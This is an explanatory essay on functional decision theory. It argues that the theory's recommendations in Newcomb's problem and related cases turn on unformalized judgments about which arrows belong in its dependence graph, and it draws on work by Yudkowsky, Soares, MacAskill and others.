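# The unformalized judgments of dependence in functional decision theory

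## What does functional decision theory ask, and what must it be told first?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two leading accounts, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). All three theories address which option an agent should take, given what she believes and wants, but they differ on what she should imagine when she weighs an option. According to FDT, her decision is the output of a mathematical function, called her decision function, that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. On this view, she should choose whichever output of the function would lead to the best outcome.

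To follow that advice, she has to know what else would be different if the output were different. FDT has no procedure for finding this out, so someone has to supply it along with the description of the case, and the verdict can depend on what they supply.

Functional decision theory grew out of largely unpublished discussion among several people. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a workshop paper (Soares and Levinstein 2017), describes the theory as a successor to Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" of 2010 and a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) of 2009. An agent who follows UDT uses the beliefs she held before she observed anything to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation she might make. A revised version of the paper appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

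### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for theories of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already predicted her choice. If the prediction was that she would take only box B, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it; otherwise the predictor left it empty. The predictor has made many such predictions, and 99% of them were right. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

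The argument for one-boxing is that people who do it nearly always get the million. The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already either in box B or not, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and states some conditions that most discussions leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. This timing matters because anything she thought beforehand could have causally influenced the prediction, and then the two arguments might not conflict.

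### One formula and a disputed arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories as versions of a single formula. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here o₁, o₂, … are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is how much the agent values outcome oⱼ (in these examples a dollar counts as one unit), and x is whatever she has observed. P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ occurs in the situation she imagines when she supposes that she does *a*. For each act, she multiplies each outcome's value by that probability and adds the products. She then takes the act with the largest sum.

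All the disagreement is about the hooked arrow. An agent's hypothetical for an act is the situation she imagines for that act. She builds one for each option and uses it to value that option, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare these hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. They adopt the philosopher James Joyce's view that EDT and CDT agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act. FDT adds another standpoint.

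An EDT agent builds her hypotheticals by conditioning. She asks how likely each outcome is given the news that she does *a*, so the hooked arrow becomes an ordinary conditional probability, P(oⱼ | x, a). According to EDT, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility under these probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had one-boxed would make it 99% likely that box B is full, for an expected $990,000. Learning that she had two-boxed would make it only 1% likely, for an expected $11,000 (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000). So she one-boxes, provided she has not already ruled out either act, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.

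Conditioning reflects every correlation, whatever its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and also tends to give her a migraine. The banana itself is harmless. Eating one raises her utility by 1, and a migraine lowers it by 20. But eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about 65% if she eats one and about 12% if she doesn't. Conditioning therefore gives expected utilities of roughly −12 with the banana and −2.4 without it. An EDT agent, at least of the simplest sort, doesn't eat the banana. A CDT agent does, and her reasoning requires the idea of an intervention.

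### Setting a variable by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version of this idea that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow. It starts from a graph in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a gas grill. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well any meat on the grill cooks. If the knob is on high and everything else is in order, the meat comes out well done.

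Now suppose that someone forces the flame to low by some outside means. To work out what follows, one

1. sets the flame to low;
2. discards the equation that normally fixes the flame, which amounts to erasing the arrows that point into it;
3. follows the arrows that lead out of the flame and recomputes whatever they reach, so that the meat comes out rare;
4. leaves everything else as it was, with the knob still on high.

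Pearl's notation for setting the flame to low by hand is do(Flame = low). Someone who does this learns nothing about the knob, whereas inferring from an observed low flame that the knob was on low would be conditioning.

Once the graph is given, the procedure requires no further judgment. Makhija (2026) proved in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* that, in deterministic models without loops, setting a variable can change an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the outcome. Such a chain does not guarantee a change, because the effects of two chains can cancel out.

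CDT is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Pearl's terms, the agent intervenes on her own act:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what causes what. V is the value of the outcome, E( … | … ) is its expected value under the stated suppositions, and OBS = x means that she has observed x. "Argmaxₐ" means the act *a* that makes the expression after it largest. When Cheryl sets the banana by hand, she erases the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. The probability of a migraine is then 26% whatever she eats, and the expected utilities are −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without it.

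In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the act to the contents of box B. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent two-boxes. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will have left box B empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

### Calculators, a scribe and the color pink

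FDT uses interventions, as CDT does, but on a different variable. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the change as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Instead of setting her physical act directly, as a CDT agent does, an FDT agent sets the output of her decision function, which changes her act and anything else that depends on that output.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a function's output and the things that would be different if that output were different. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Neither calculator acts on the other, but both compute the same function, and what each displays depends on that function's output.

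Two calculators need not be causally linked to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They use this example because any two calculators on Earth share much of the same history, so their agreement could be attributed to a common cause.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends subjunctively on the calculator's output, because a different output would have caused her to write a different note. Correlation alone is not enough. If her calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

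In both the scribe's case and the pink one, the test is to ask, "Had this been different, would that have been different?" An FDT agent must ask the same question about the output of a mathematical function, which could no more have been different than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. This raises a separate difficulty, which can be set aside here. Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy, saying that it is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. An FDT agent who imagines a different output imagines changes in everything that subjunctively depends on it, and in nothing else.

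### The equation and its inputs

In symbols, as equation (4) of their paper:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

The left-hand side is the decision function, whose three inputs, in brackets, are the agent's probabilities P, a graph G, and her observations x. Her goals enter through V. The underlined expression on the right is a variable inside her own model of the world that stands for her decision function's output on exactly those inputs. She can name this variable without knowing its value, just as one can write down "6288 + 1048" before working out the sum, so the definition isn't circular. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. The agent sets the variable to each available act in turn, recomputes what is downstream of it in G, and returns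 the act that gives V the highest expected value.

A CDT agent conditions on what she observes, whereas an FDT agent has a separate variable for each observation she might make, and her actual observation determines which of these variables she sets. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so x drops out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies, though they say it makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

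The graph is no longer a purely causal one. It is a dependence graph, whose arrows show which variables change when the decision function's output changes, by causation or otherwise. For Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares draw these arrows:

- from the decision function to the act;
- from the decision function to the prediction;
- from the prediction to the contents of box B;
- from the act, and from the contents of box B, to the payoff.

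If the agent sets the decision function's output to one-boxing, her act becomes one-boxing, the prediction changes along the second arrow, and box B is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets the output to two-boxing, the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected payoff to $11,000. So she one-boxes. The second arrow means only that she imagines the prediction changing when she imagines her decision function returning something else, not that she believes her choice sends a signal back to the predictor.

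The FDT agent's figures are the same as the EDT agent's, but she calculated them by following the arrows in her graph, and she would have ignored a correlation that no arrow accounted for. In simpler situations, where the act causes everything that correlates with it, followers of all three theories do the same thing.

### Drawing the graph, then calculating

G, the dependency structure, is one of the inputs in the brackets. Equation (4) has no answer without it, just as "6288 +" has no answer without a second number. Yudkowsky and Soares say that G must be "given as an input to FDT", as the causal structure is for CDT, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct G.

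Reaching a verdict in FDT takes two stages. First, the modeller draws a graph, judging for each variable in the case whether it depends on the decision function and so needs an arrow from it. Second, the modeller calculates the expected value of each act. Two people who start from the same probabilities, payoffs and graph will get the same values, whatever they think of the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares follow this order. For each dilemma they write down a probability distribution and a graph for Fiona, a fictional agent who follows equation (4), and then evaluate the equation on those inputs. The graph represents Fiona's picture of her situation rather than the situation itself. They consider only cases in which her picture is accurate, which is sensible because giving an agent a model of checkers when she is playing chess reveals little about how she makes decisions. But they stipulate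 this accuracy in the first stage, and evaluating the equation does not test it.

A single judgment made in drawing the graph can determine what FDT recommends. If we erase the arrow from the decision function to the prediction in the graph for Newcomb's problem, and leave the payoffs and the equation unchanged, setting the function's output changes the agent's act but not the contents of box B. The probability that the box is full is then the same *p* in both hypotheticals, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher and the FDT agent takes both boxes.

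## What do the theory's authors say is missing?

A single arrow in the graph can decide what FDT recommends, but the equation doesn't specify whether the modeller should draw it. The theory's authors acknowledge this, as they did in work on the theories FDT grew out of, before it had its present name. Some of their admissions concern only one kind of arrow, but one extends to whether a correct graph exists at all.

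### A node for the answer to a sum

The practice of putting mathematical facts into a causal graph goes back to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). His example is two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone inspects them transistor by transistor and confirms that both work, but doesn't do the multiplication herself. A reliable source tells her the answer is either 669186 or 669168, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

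In an ordinary causal graph, the only link between the calculators is their shared history, such as the factory that made them. Once she knows the complete physical state of both machines, that history gives her no further information, so the graph treats the two displays as independent. The probability that both will show 669186 is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But she knows that the displays will match, so she should assign it 50%. To fix this, Yudkowsky added a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The node represents her uncertainty about the result of the multiplication, and he denied that using it implies that numbers physically move transistors. He then added the same kind of node for the agent's decision, representing the output of the computation she is carrying out.

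This is a good argument for connecting two machines that run the same computation, because a graph without the connection gets the probabilities wrong. It helps less with a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000 and doesn't run an exact copy of the agent. The agent's and predictor's computations can't share a node because they sometimes disagree, but they still need a connection because each is strong evidence about the other. Yudkowsky drew an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He reasoned that the predictor's simulation probably reflects the agent's computation, and that altering the agent's computation would change the simulation, but altering the simulation wouldn't change the agent.

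He called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and blamed the kind of diagram he was using. Causal graphs are built on Bayesian networks, whose arrows represent how the probability of one thing depends on another. Such networks suit physical mechanisms. If A tends to cause B and B tends to cause C, someone who knows A is still unsure about C, and learning B tells her more. But if A mathematically implies B and B implies C, anyone who knows A can prove C, and learning B adds nothing. He wrote that if his arrow ever led an agent to imagine a world she could know to be inconsistent, theorists would have to discard it and look for something better.

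The concession covers only imperfect predictors, and Yudkowsky didn't think it affected his advice in any case he discussed, provided the predictor was nearly always right. He also left open how to assign prior probabilities to unknown mathematical results. He thought this question was separate from how to decide, and wrote that "ask a human mathematician" would do for the moment. He postponed the formal statement of his decision algorithm because he wanted to add further steps to it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an early online summary, offers only a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could rebuild the theory.

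### A graph that no one can yet construct

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) set a more demanding standard: a formal procedure that, given a description of any environment and an agent within it, identifies the best action available to that agent. By this standard, a theory that needs someone to draw the graph first is unfinished. They were thinking of artificial agents, whose designers can't redraw the graph for every new situation.

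Soares and Fallenstein examined UDT, including a version in which the agent intervenes on a graph much as an FDT agent does. They wrote that it was not clear how to represent logical relations in such a graph, or how a change to one node should spread to the others. The second doubt goes further than anything in *Timeless Decision Theory*, since it concerns how to use the graph as well as how to get one.

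They concluded that UDT, "like CDT", is underspecified. CDT is underspecified because a really accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no single part labelled "the action". Someone has to decide which parts to group together as the action, and this gets difficult if the agent is spread over several computers, or if some choices take so much computation that the agent overheats. UDT needs the same grouping, but it also needs a way to identify an algorithm separately from the hardware that runs it, and to recognize the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language or disguised. They judged this to be significantly harder.

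Even a perfect detector of copies might not be enough, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In their example, the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise.

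Suppose the modeller draws an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action and adds a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. Now suppose the modeller draws arrows only to exact copies, and this opponent isn't one. The opponent then cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects.

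Soares and Fallenstein thought UDT should use the graph with the arrow but had no general method for producing it. They were also unsure about algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and about other agents who act on a poor model of her. A satisfactory account would have to specify how every other algorithm changes when the agent's algorithm returns something different.

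Their most serious doubt is whether such an account is possible. They asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it returned something other than what it does return, and what would follow for other algorithms. They wrote that it is not clear that these questions are meaningful, or that a satisfactory method of answering them exists. They gave a short section to the possibility that the problem is too hard, but ended by saying they were optimistic.

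This is the broadest admission in the three works. More research might show how to find the right arrows, but if the questions have no meaning, there are no right arrows to find, and it makes no sense to call a dependence graph accurate. FDT's authors were assuming that right arrows exist when they later stipulated that Fiona's graph accurately portrays her situation.

### The undefined operator

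Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT without solving a problem that they first acknowledge in their informal account of subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent has to reason about counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible, and there is no satisfactory account of how to do so. They call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and they point out that an FDT agent needs only a limited range of counterpossibles, such as those about how a predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. They say these may be easier to handle than counterpossibles in general.

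Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a way to avoid counterpossibles. An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible, and then imitate whichever function did best. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has predicted the function she really uses. If she imagines only that she has a different one, the prediction stays the same, and two-boxing again looks $1,000 better. To avoid this, she must imagine that the predictor predicts as if her real function behaved like the new one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this again requires a counterpossible.

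They say an FDT agent should imagine changes in exactly the things that depend on her decision function's output, but "for the moment" they set aside how she achieves "this feat of imagination". Her hypotheticals therefore have a condition to meet, but neither she nor anyone modelling her has a way to tell whether they meet it.

The formal part of the paper shows more exactly what is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a version of the theory that has no graph:

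FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | true( FDT(P̲, x̲) = a ) )

This resembles equation (4), except that "true" replaces "do" and G is gone. The "true" operator would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities P to describe a situation in which that sentence holds. Their example uses two conjectures about prime numbers, both unproved when they wrote. Given "true", an agent could work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if, contrary to fact, the twin prime conjecture were false. She could likewise work out how likely box B would be to contain the million if her decision function returned two-boxing.

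An agent with a working "true" operator would not need a dependence graph, because the operator would determine what else changes. But Yudkowsky and Soares say it's not clear how to define one. They instead use Pearl's "do" operator, which is well defined but works only on a graph. The graph, G, therefore has to specify what else changes. Equation (4) is precise only because it takes this information as an input, and how to work it out remains unsolved.

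They mention another possible approach, conditioning on logical facts as an EDT agent conditions on her act, which would produce an evidential version of FDT. This would require conditional probabilities that make sense when the condition is a false mathematical sentence, such as "this function returns two-boxing" when it in fact returns one-boxing. They say that no formal definition of such probabilities exists, and they give this as their reason for requiring the dependency structure as an input.

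The authors call the question of how to deduce that structure "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They add that it isn't clear whether anyone can construct a satisfactory graph of this kind within Pearl's framework. In their conclusion, they list this problem first among the new questions that FDT raises.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not, however, extend this doubt to the graphs in their own paper. They claim that FDT lets an agent do well in a "principled and routinized manner", with no ad hoc adjustments for new kinds of problem. The calculation is routine, but it is harder to say whether the graphs are free of ad hoc adjustment, because without a rule for drawing them nobody can check that the modeller applied the same standard each time. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that FDT gives a step-by-step procedure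 to someone who already has a probabilistic model and a theory of subjunctive dependencies.

### Doesn't CDT need a graph too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't disqualify FDT, because CDT's equation also takes a graph, G, as given. A CDT agent can't calculate anything until someone tells her what causes what, and philosophers don't usually reject CDT for that reason.

This is right as far as it goes. A decision theory doesn't have to be a complete theory of the world, and all three theories take the agent's probabilities as given. Nobody runs experiments to obtain the causal graph for Newcomb's problem. The modeller reads it off the story, in which the predictor has already filled the boxes and left. CDT is incomplete too, as Soares and Fallenstein pointed out, because it hasn't fully settled what counts as the action.

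But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that equation (4) rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's equation, because Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done this for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

A wet sidewalk, an example that Yudkowsky discusses, shows how the causal method works. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. In the causal graph for this example, the season affects slipperiness only through wetness, so the sidewalk should be equally slippery on equally wet days in different seasons. If it isn't, the graph is missing an arrow.

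Different graphs may fit the same data, so observation can't always tell them apart, but sometimes she can experiment. To test whether a wet sidewalk causes rain, she can flip a coin each day and pour water on the sidewalk if it lands heads. Without the coin, she might put off pouring the water until the rain stopped, which would create a correlation between her pouring and the rain. If it rains as often on the days she pours water as on the days she doesn't, wetting the sidewalk doesn't cause rain.

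When two people disagree about an arrow in a causal graph, they can often say what evidence would settle the disagreement. The parity argument shows that FDT may take a graph as input, but it doesn't justify any particular arrow in that graph, and FDT's verdicts depend on particular arrows.

### What could an experiment on a function be?

To test an arrow from a decision function in the same way, an experimenter would have to set the function's output on a given input and see what else changed. Nobody can do that, just as nobody can change the answer to a sum. An experimenter can do several similar things, but none of them tests the arrow.

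Someone could rewire one of two calculators to show a wrong answer, and the other would still show the right one. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist who proposes the equivalent experiment for Newcomb's problem. A force that the predictor doesn't know about presses the "only box B" button for an agent who would have taken both boxes. Box B is empty, so she gets nothing, as CDT says she would. But this experiment sets the agent's act without changing her decision function, so an FDT agent would expect the same result.

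The experimenter could instead reprogram the agent before the predictor examines the agent. The prediction would then probably change, which is the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2010 for the direction of his arrow. The experiment is sound, but it detects causal influence, and a CDT agent would accept its result. It doesn't detect the dependence that FDT is supposed to add. If someone reprograms a human calculator to subtract, the alien calculator at the other end of the universe goes on adding, although according to Yudkowsky and Soares both displays depend on the same function. Timing is another difficulty. If the experimenter reprograms the agent after the predictor has left, the contents of box B stay the same, but the FDT graph has its arrow at the moment of choice.

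Yudkowsky makes a third suggestion, that an agent who follows his theory can try the other option. If she takes both boxes "just once for curiosity", she'll find box B empty, as in her hypothetical, because the predictor will have foreseen her curiosity and left out the million. He counts this in his theory's favour, since a CDT agent who tried one-boxing would find a million dollars that was missing from her hypothetical. Yet he also says that EDT, CDT and his own theory are all "eternally unfalsifiable", because they disagree about the results of decisions that the agent doesn't make.

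The second remark limits the first. An agent who two-boxes out of curiosity has a motive she lacked before, so her decision function has a different input. In FDT's terms, she has observed the value of one variable, but the dispute was about what would happen if a different variable had a value it doesn't have. The trial is relevant only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter, and deciding that they are is another judgment about the model.

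Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can observe counterfactuals, and recommends choosing whichever rule for imagining them brings the best results. This gives a clear answer in Newcomb's problem, where people who imagine the prediction changing with their choice tend to leave with a million dollars. But EDT agents do too, and they have no dependence graph, so the money is a reason to take one box but not evidence that an arrow from the choice to the prediction belongs in the graph.

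## Why is the prediction in Newcomb's problem said to depend on the agent's decision?

An FDT agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether its graph has an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. This table gives the expected payoff of each act with and without the arrow, where *p* is the probability that box B is full in the graph without it.

| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
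|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

One-boxing is $979,000 better with the arrow and $1,000 worse without it. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's expected payoff from one-boxing. This is a slip for $990,000, since they put the chance of the million at 0.99.)

### One record, two graphs

The predictor's record may not settle whether the model should have an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. Suppose 1,000 people have faced the predictor. Of the 500 who took only box B, 495 found the million, and of the 500 who took both boxes, 5 did. A modeller who draws the arrow can easily explain this record by saying that the prediction follows the decision function, with an error 1% of the time.

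A modeller who omits the arrow from the decision function to the prediction can explain the same figures with an earlier trait. People one-box if they have the trait and two-box if they don't, and the predictor detects it with 99% accuracy. In this graph, the trait has one arrow to the decision function and another to the prediction. If an agent intervenes to set her decision function, she removes the arrow from the trait to the function, and the prediction doesn't change. Box B is then full with probability 0.5, because 500 of the 1,000 people found it full. One-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Both graphs fit the record perfectly, and a million more trials of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

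Yudkowsky and Soares draw very similar graphs for their CDT agent and for Fiona, their FDT agent. In the CDT agent's graph, a predisposition is the common cause of the act and the prediction. In Fiona's graph, her decision function takes the place of the predisposition. They have therefore judged that the predictor detected the function itself, rather than some earlier fact about Fiona that inclined her toward one decision.

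Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, traced the whole paradox to a gap of this kind in the story. They compared two ways of building the joint probability of the agent's choice, *y*, and the prediction, *g*. A one-boxer writes it as P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*). The prediction algorithm fixes P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the agent picks P(*y*). A two-boxer writes it as P(*g*) × P(*y*), which makes the prediction independent of the choice. Wolpert and Benford argued that these two models are incompatible and that the story doesn't specify which one applies.

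They are right that the story is incomplete, but their formula for the two-boxer doesn't represent two-boxing fairly. If choice and prediction were independent, one-boxers would find the million no more often than two-boxers, but in the record above they find it 99 times as often. A CDT agent accepts the record and denies only that the correlation would persist if she set her act by an intervention. The arrow is a claim about that intervention, which a joint probability for *y* and *g* doesn't cover.

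### What the story tells us about the predictor

Nozick left the predictor's method open. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's restatement of the problem and his comments on letters from readers of *Scientific American*. In the restatement, the predictor is a being with a long record of correct predictions. Nozick wrote that we may imagine it as a graduate student from another planet who first measures the state of our brains, or as God.

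A predictor could have a good record without examining anybody. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only box B and 37 favoured taking both. Someone who always predicted one-boxing would have been right about 71% of those 126 readers. If 99 people in 100 preferred one box, the same prediction would be right 99% of the time. Such a predictor would fill box B for everyone, so an agent who knew this would take both boxes whether she followed EDT, CDT or FDT.

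The usual figures require the predictor to be correct for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Many of Nozick's correspondents calculated how far this reliability could fall before they would switch to two-boxing, and the threshold was 50.05%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, too, say only that the predictor is reliable when they state the problem. They describe how it predicts when they argue for the arrow. Their predictor "builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behavior", so the agent has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. When she imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the twin two-boxes and that box B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares later present this account as something "we can assume", and allow the model to be a mental picture, some notes or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the agent and the model always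 agree. If the model is imperfect, they say, the link is weaker but still exists.

This is a reasonable argument for the arrow if there is a twin, since the agent and the model are then like two calculators working on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the prediction and the act are "logically constrained to be equivalent" insofar as the predictor makes no errors. But this is true of every predictor, because an error-free prediction matches the act by definition, even if it came from a coin toss. The reason to draw the arrow for some predictors and not others therefore has to be the twin.

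The twin would also make the timing of the prediction irrelevant. Some readers told Nozick that they would try to settle on one box if the predictor was still watching them think, but would take both if it had made its prediction before they considered the problem. They were treating the link between their decision and the prediction as causal. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a good model of the agent that ran yesterday computes the same function that she computes today, so she imagines both answers changing together.

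### Predictors who have no model of the agent

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), objected that a predictor doesn't need a copy of the agent. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor might only ask where the agent comes from. It might know how she has behaved in the past. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she'll struggle to leave the box behind.

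The predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm or anything like it in any of these cases. MacAskill concludes that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats the correlation as merely statistical, like the matching colours of two pink calculators. The modeller then draws no arrow, and the FDT agent two-boxes. MacAskill thinks this would happen in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT.

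One could answer that the prediction depends subjunctively on the decision in these cases too. MacAskill replies that nobody can tell whether this is true without an account of subjunctive dependence, and that the lack of such an account makes FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

His examples raise different difficulties. Nationality is the clearest case, because nothing an agent decides in front of the boxes would make her Scottish. Past behaviour is harder to classify. The same decision function may have produced her earlier choices, but from different inputs, and in equation (4) she sets the function's output only for the inputs she has now. The modeller has to judge whether she should imagine her earlier choices changing as well. In the green box example, the predictor influences the agent, because the paint makes her more likely to take both boxes, which helps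 the prediction come true.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog added a predictor who finds out whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, and another who checks whether she has a gene that correlates strongly with two-boxing.

Bentham's Bulldog uses the gene to argue that an FDT agent can't avoid judgments about dependence by asking how likely the million would be if she learned that her decision function returned one-boxing. If she learned this, she would think that she probably lacked the gene and that box B was probably full, so she would take one box. But the gene was there before she decided, and FDT isn't supposed to respond to that kind of correlation, so deciding this way would turn FDT into a version of EDT.

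### Can an FDT agent simply take both boxes?

In a reply beneath MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who defends FDT, suggested that an FDT agent could accept two-boxing in such cases. He said that a Newcomb problem could be "evidential" without being "functional", meaning that the agent's choice could be good evidence about the money even though the money didn't depend on her decision function. In the same discussion, an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly said that an agent should one-box if the predictor uses features that she controls by deciding to one-box, and two-box if it uses features that she can't control, such as being Scottish.

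Another reader pointed out that if the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an English player cannot win the million. If 99% of Scots one-box, 99% of the English two-box, and equal numbers of each take part, the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, as in the standard problem. But every English one-boxer finds an empty box. An agent who knows that she is English therefore has no reason to take one box, even if she follows EDT.

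So nationality is a weak example for MacAskill's purpose, because the usual case for one-boxing disappears once the agent knows her own nationality. The gene is a better example because she may not know whether she carries it. If she doesn't, her choice is still evidence about what is in box B, so an EDT agent takes one box, while an FDT agent whose graph has no arrow takes both.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, accepts two-boxing against both predictors. It proposes a version of FDT in which the agent follows CDT unless she finds a process that matches her own decision process and that she can exploit. A simulation of her can provide such a match, but a gene or a nationality can't. On this view, Scots who one-box against the nationality predictor are making a mistake. If they realized this and took both boxes, they would leave with $1,001,000,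 at least until the predictor noticed that they had changed their behavior.

MacAskill replies to Demski that FDT then loses much of its original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. I think he is right about one common argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers get rich. People who one-box against the gene predictor get rich too. An FDT agent who takes both boxes there has to say that the one-boxers are rich because they lacked the gene, not because of their choice. A CDT agent says much the same about one-boxers in the standard problem. A defender of FDT who accepts this explanation in the gene case but rejects it in the standard problem needs an independent reason to think that the prediction depends on the decision only in the standard problem.

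Demski was also somewhat uncomfortable with the two-boxing answer. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, and was happy to require that a future theory of dependence fix this. He also suggested that nationality might not be entirely independent of the decision. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is part of why they and the agent two-box. If she imagines herself one-boxing, perhaps she should imagine those Scots one-boxing too.

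Demski thought that a change of 10% might be too small to alter the prediction. But one-boxing costs $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, so a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 that the change would alter the prediction is enough to favor one-boxing. Because such a weak link can reverse the verdict, it is harder to be confident that there is no link to draw.

### Does good prediction require a copy?

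Someone who wants to defend one-boxing in more cases could argue that a sufficiently reliable predictor must be tracking the decision itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues along these lines in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. In his example, an agent counts the letters in a few names and words, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor would need to know a great deal about her to foresee this. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably predict this choice should be able to predict anything else about her. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of her.

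If he is right, reliability alone justifies the arrow, and MacAskill's predictors could never be reliable enough to matter. The argument works for a predictor who would be right about any agent, however strangely she reached her decision, but not for one who is right about 99% of people. Hardly anybody decides by counting letters, so a predictor could get most people right from a few facts about them and still be wrong about those who do.

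A strong record is still evidence that there is a twin, though not proof. If a predictor remains 99% accurate with people who have studied the problem, changed their minds several times and decided for unusual reasons, it is harder to believe that the predictor only looks at a gene.

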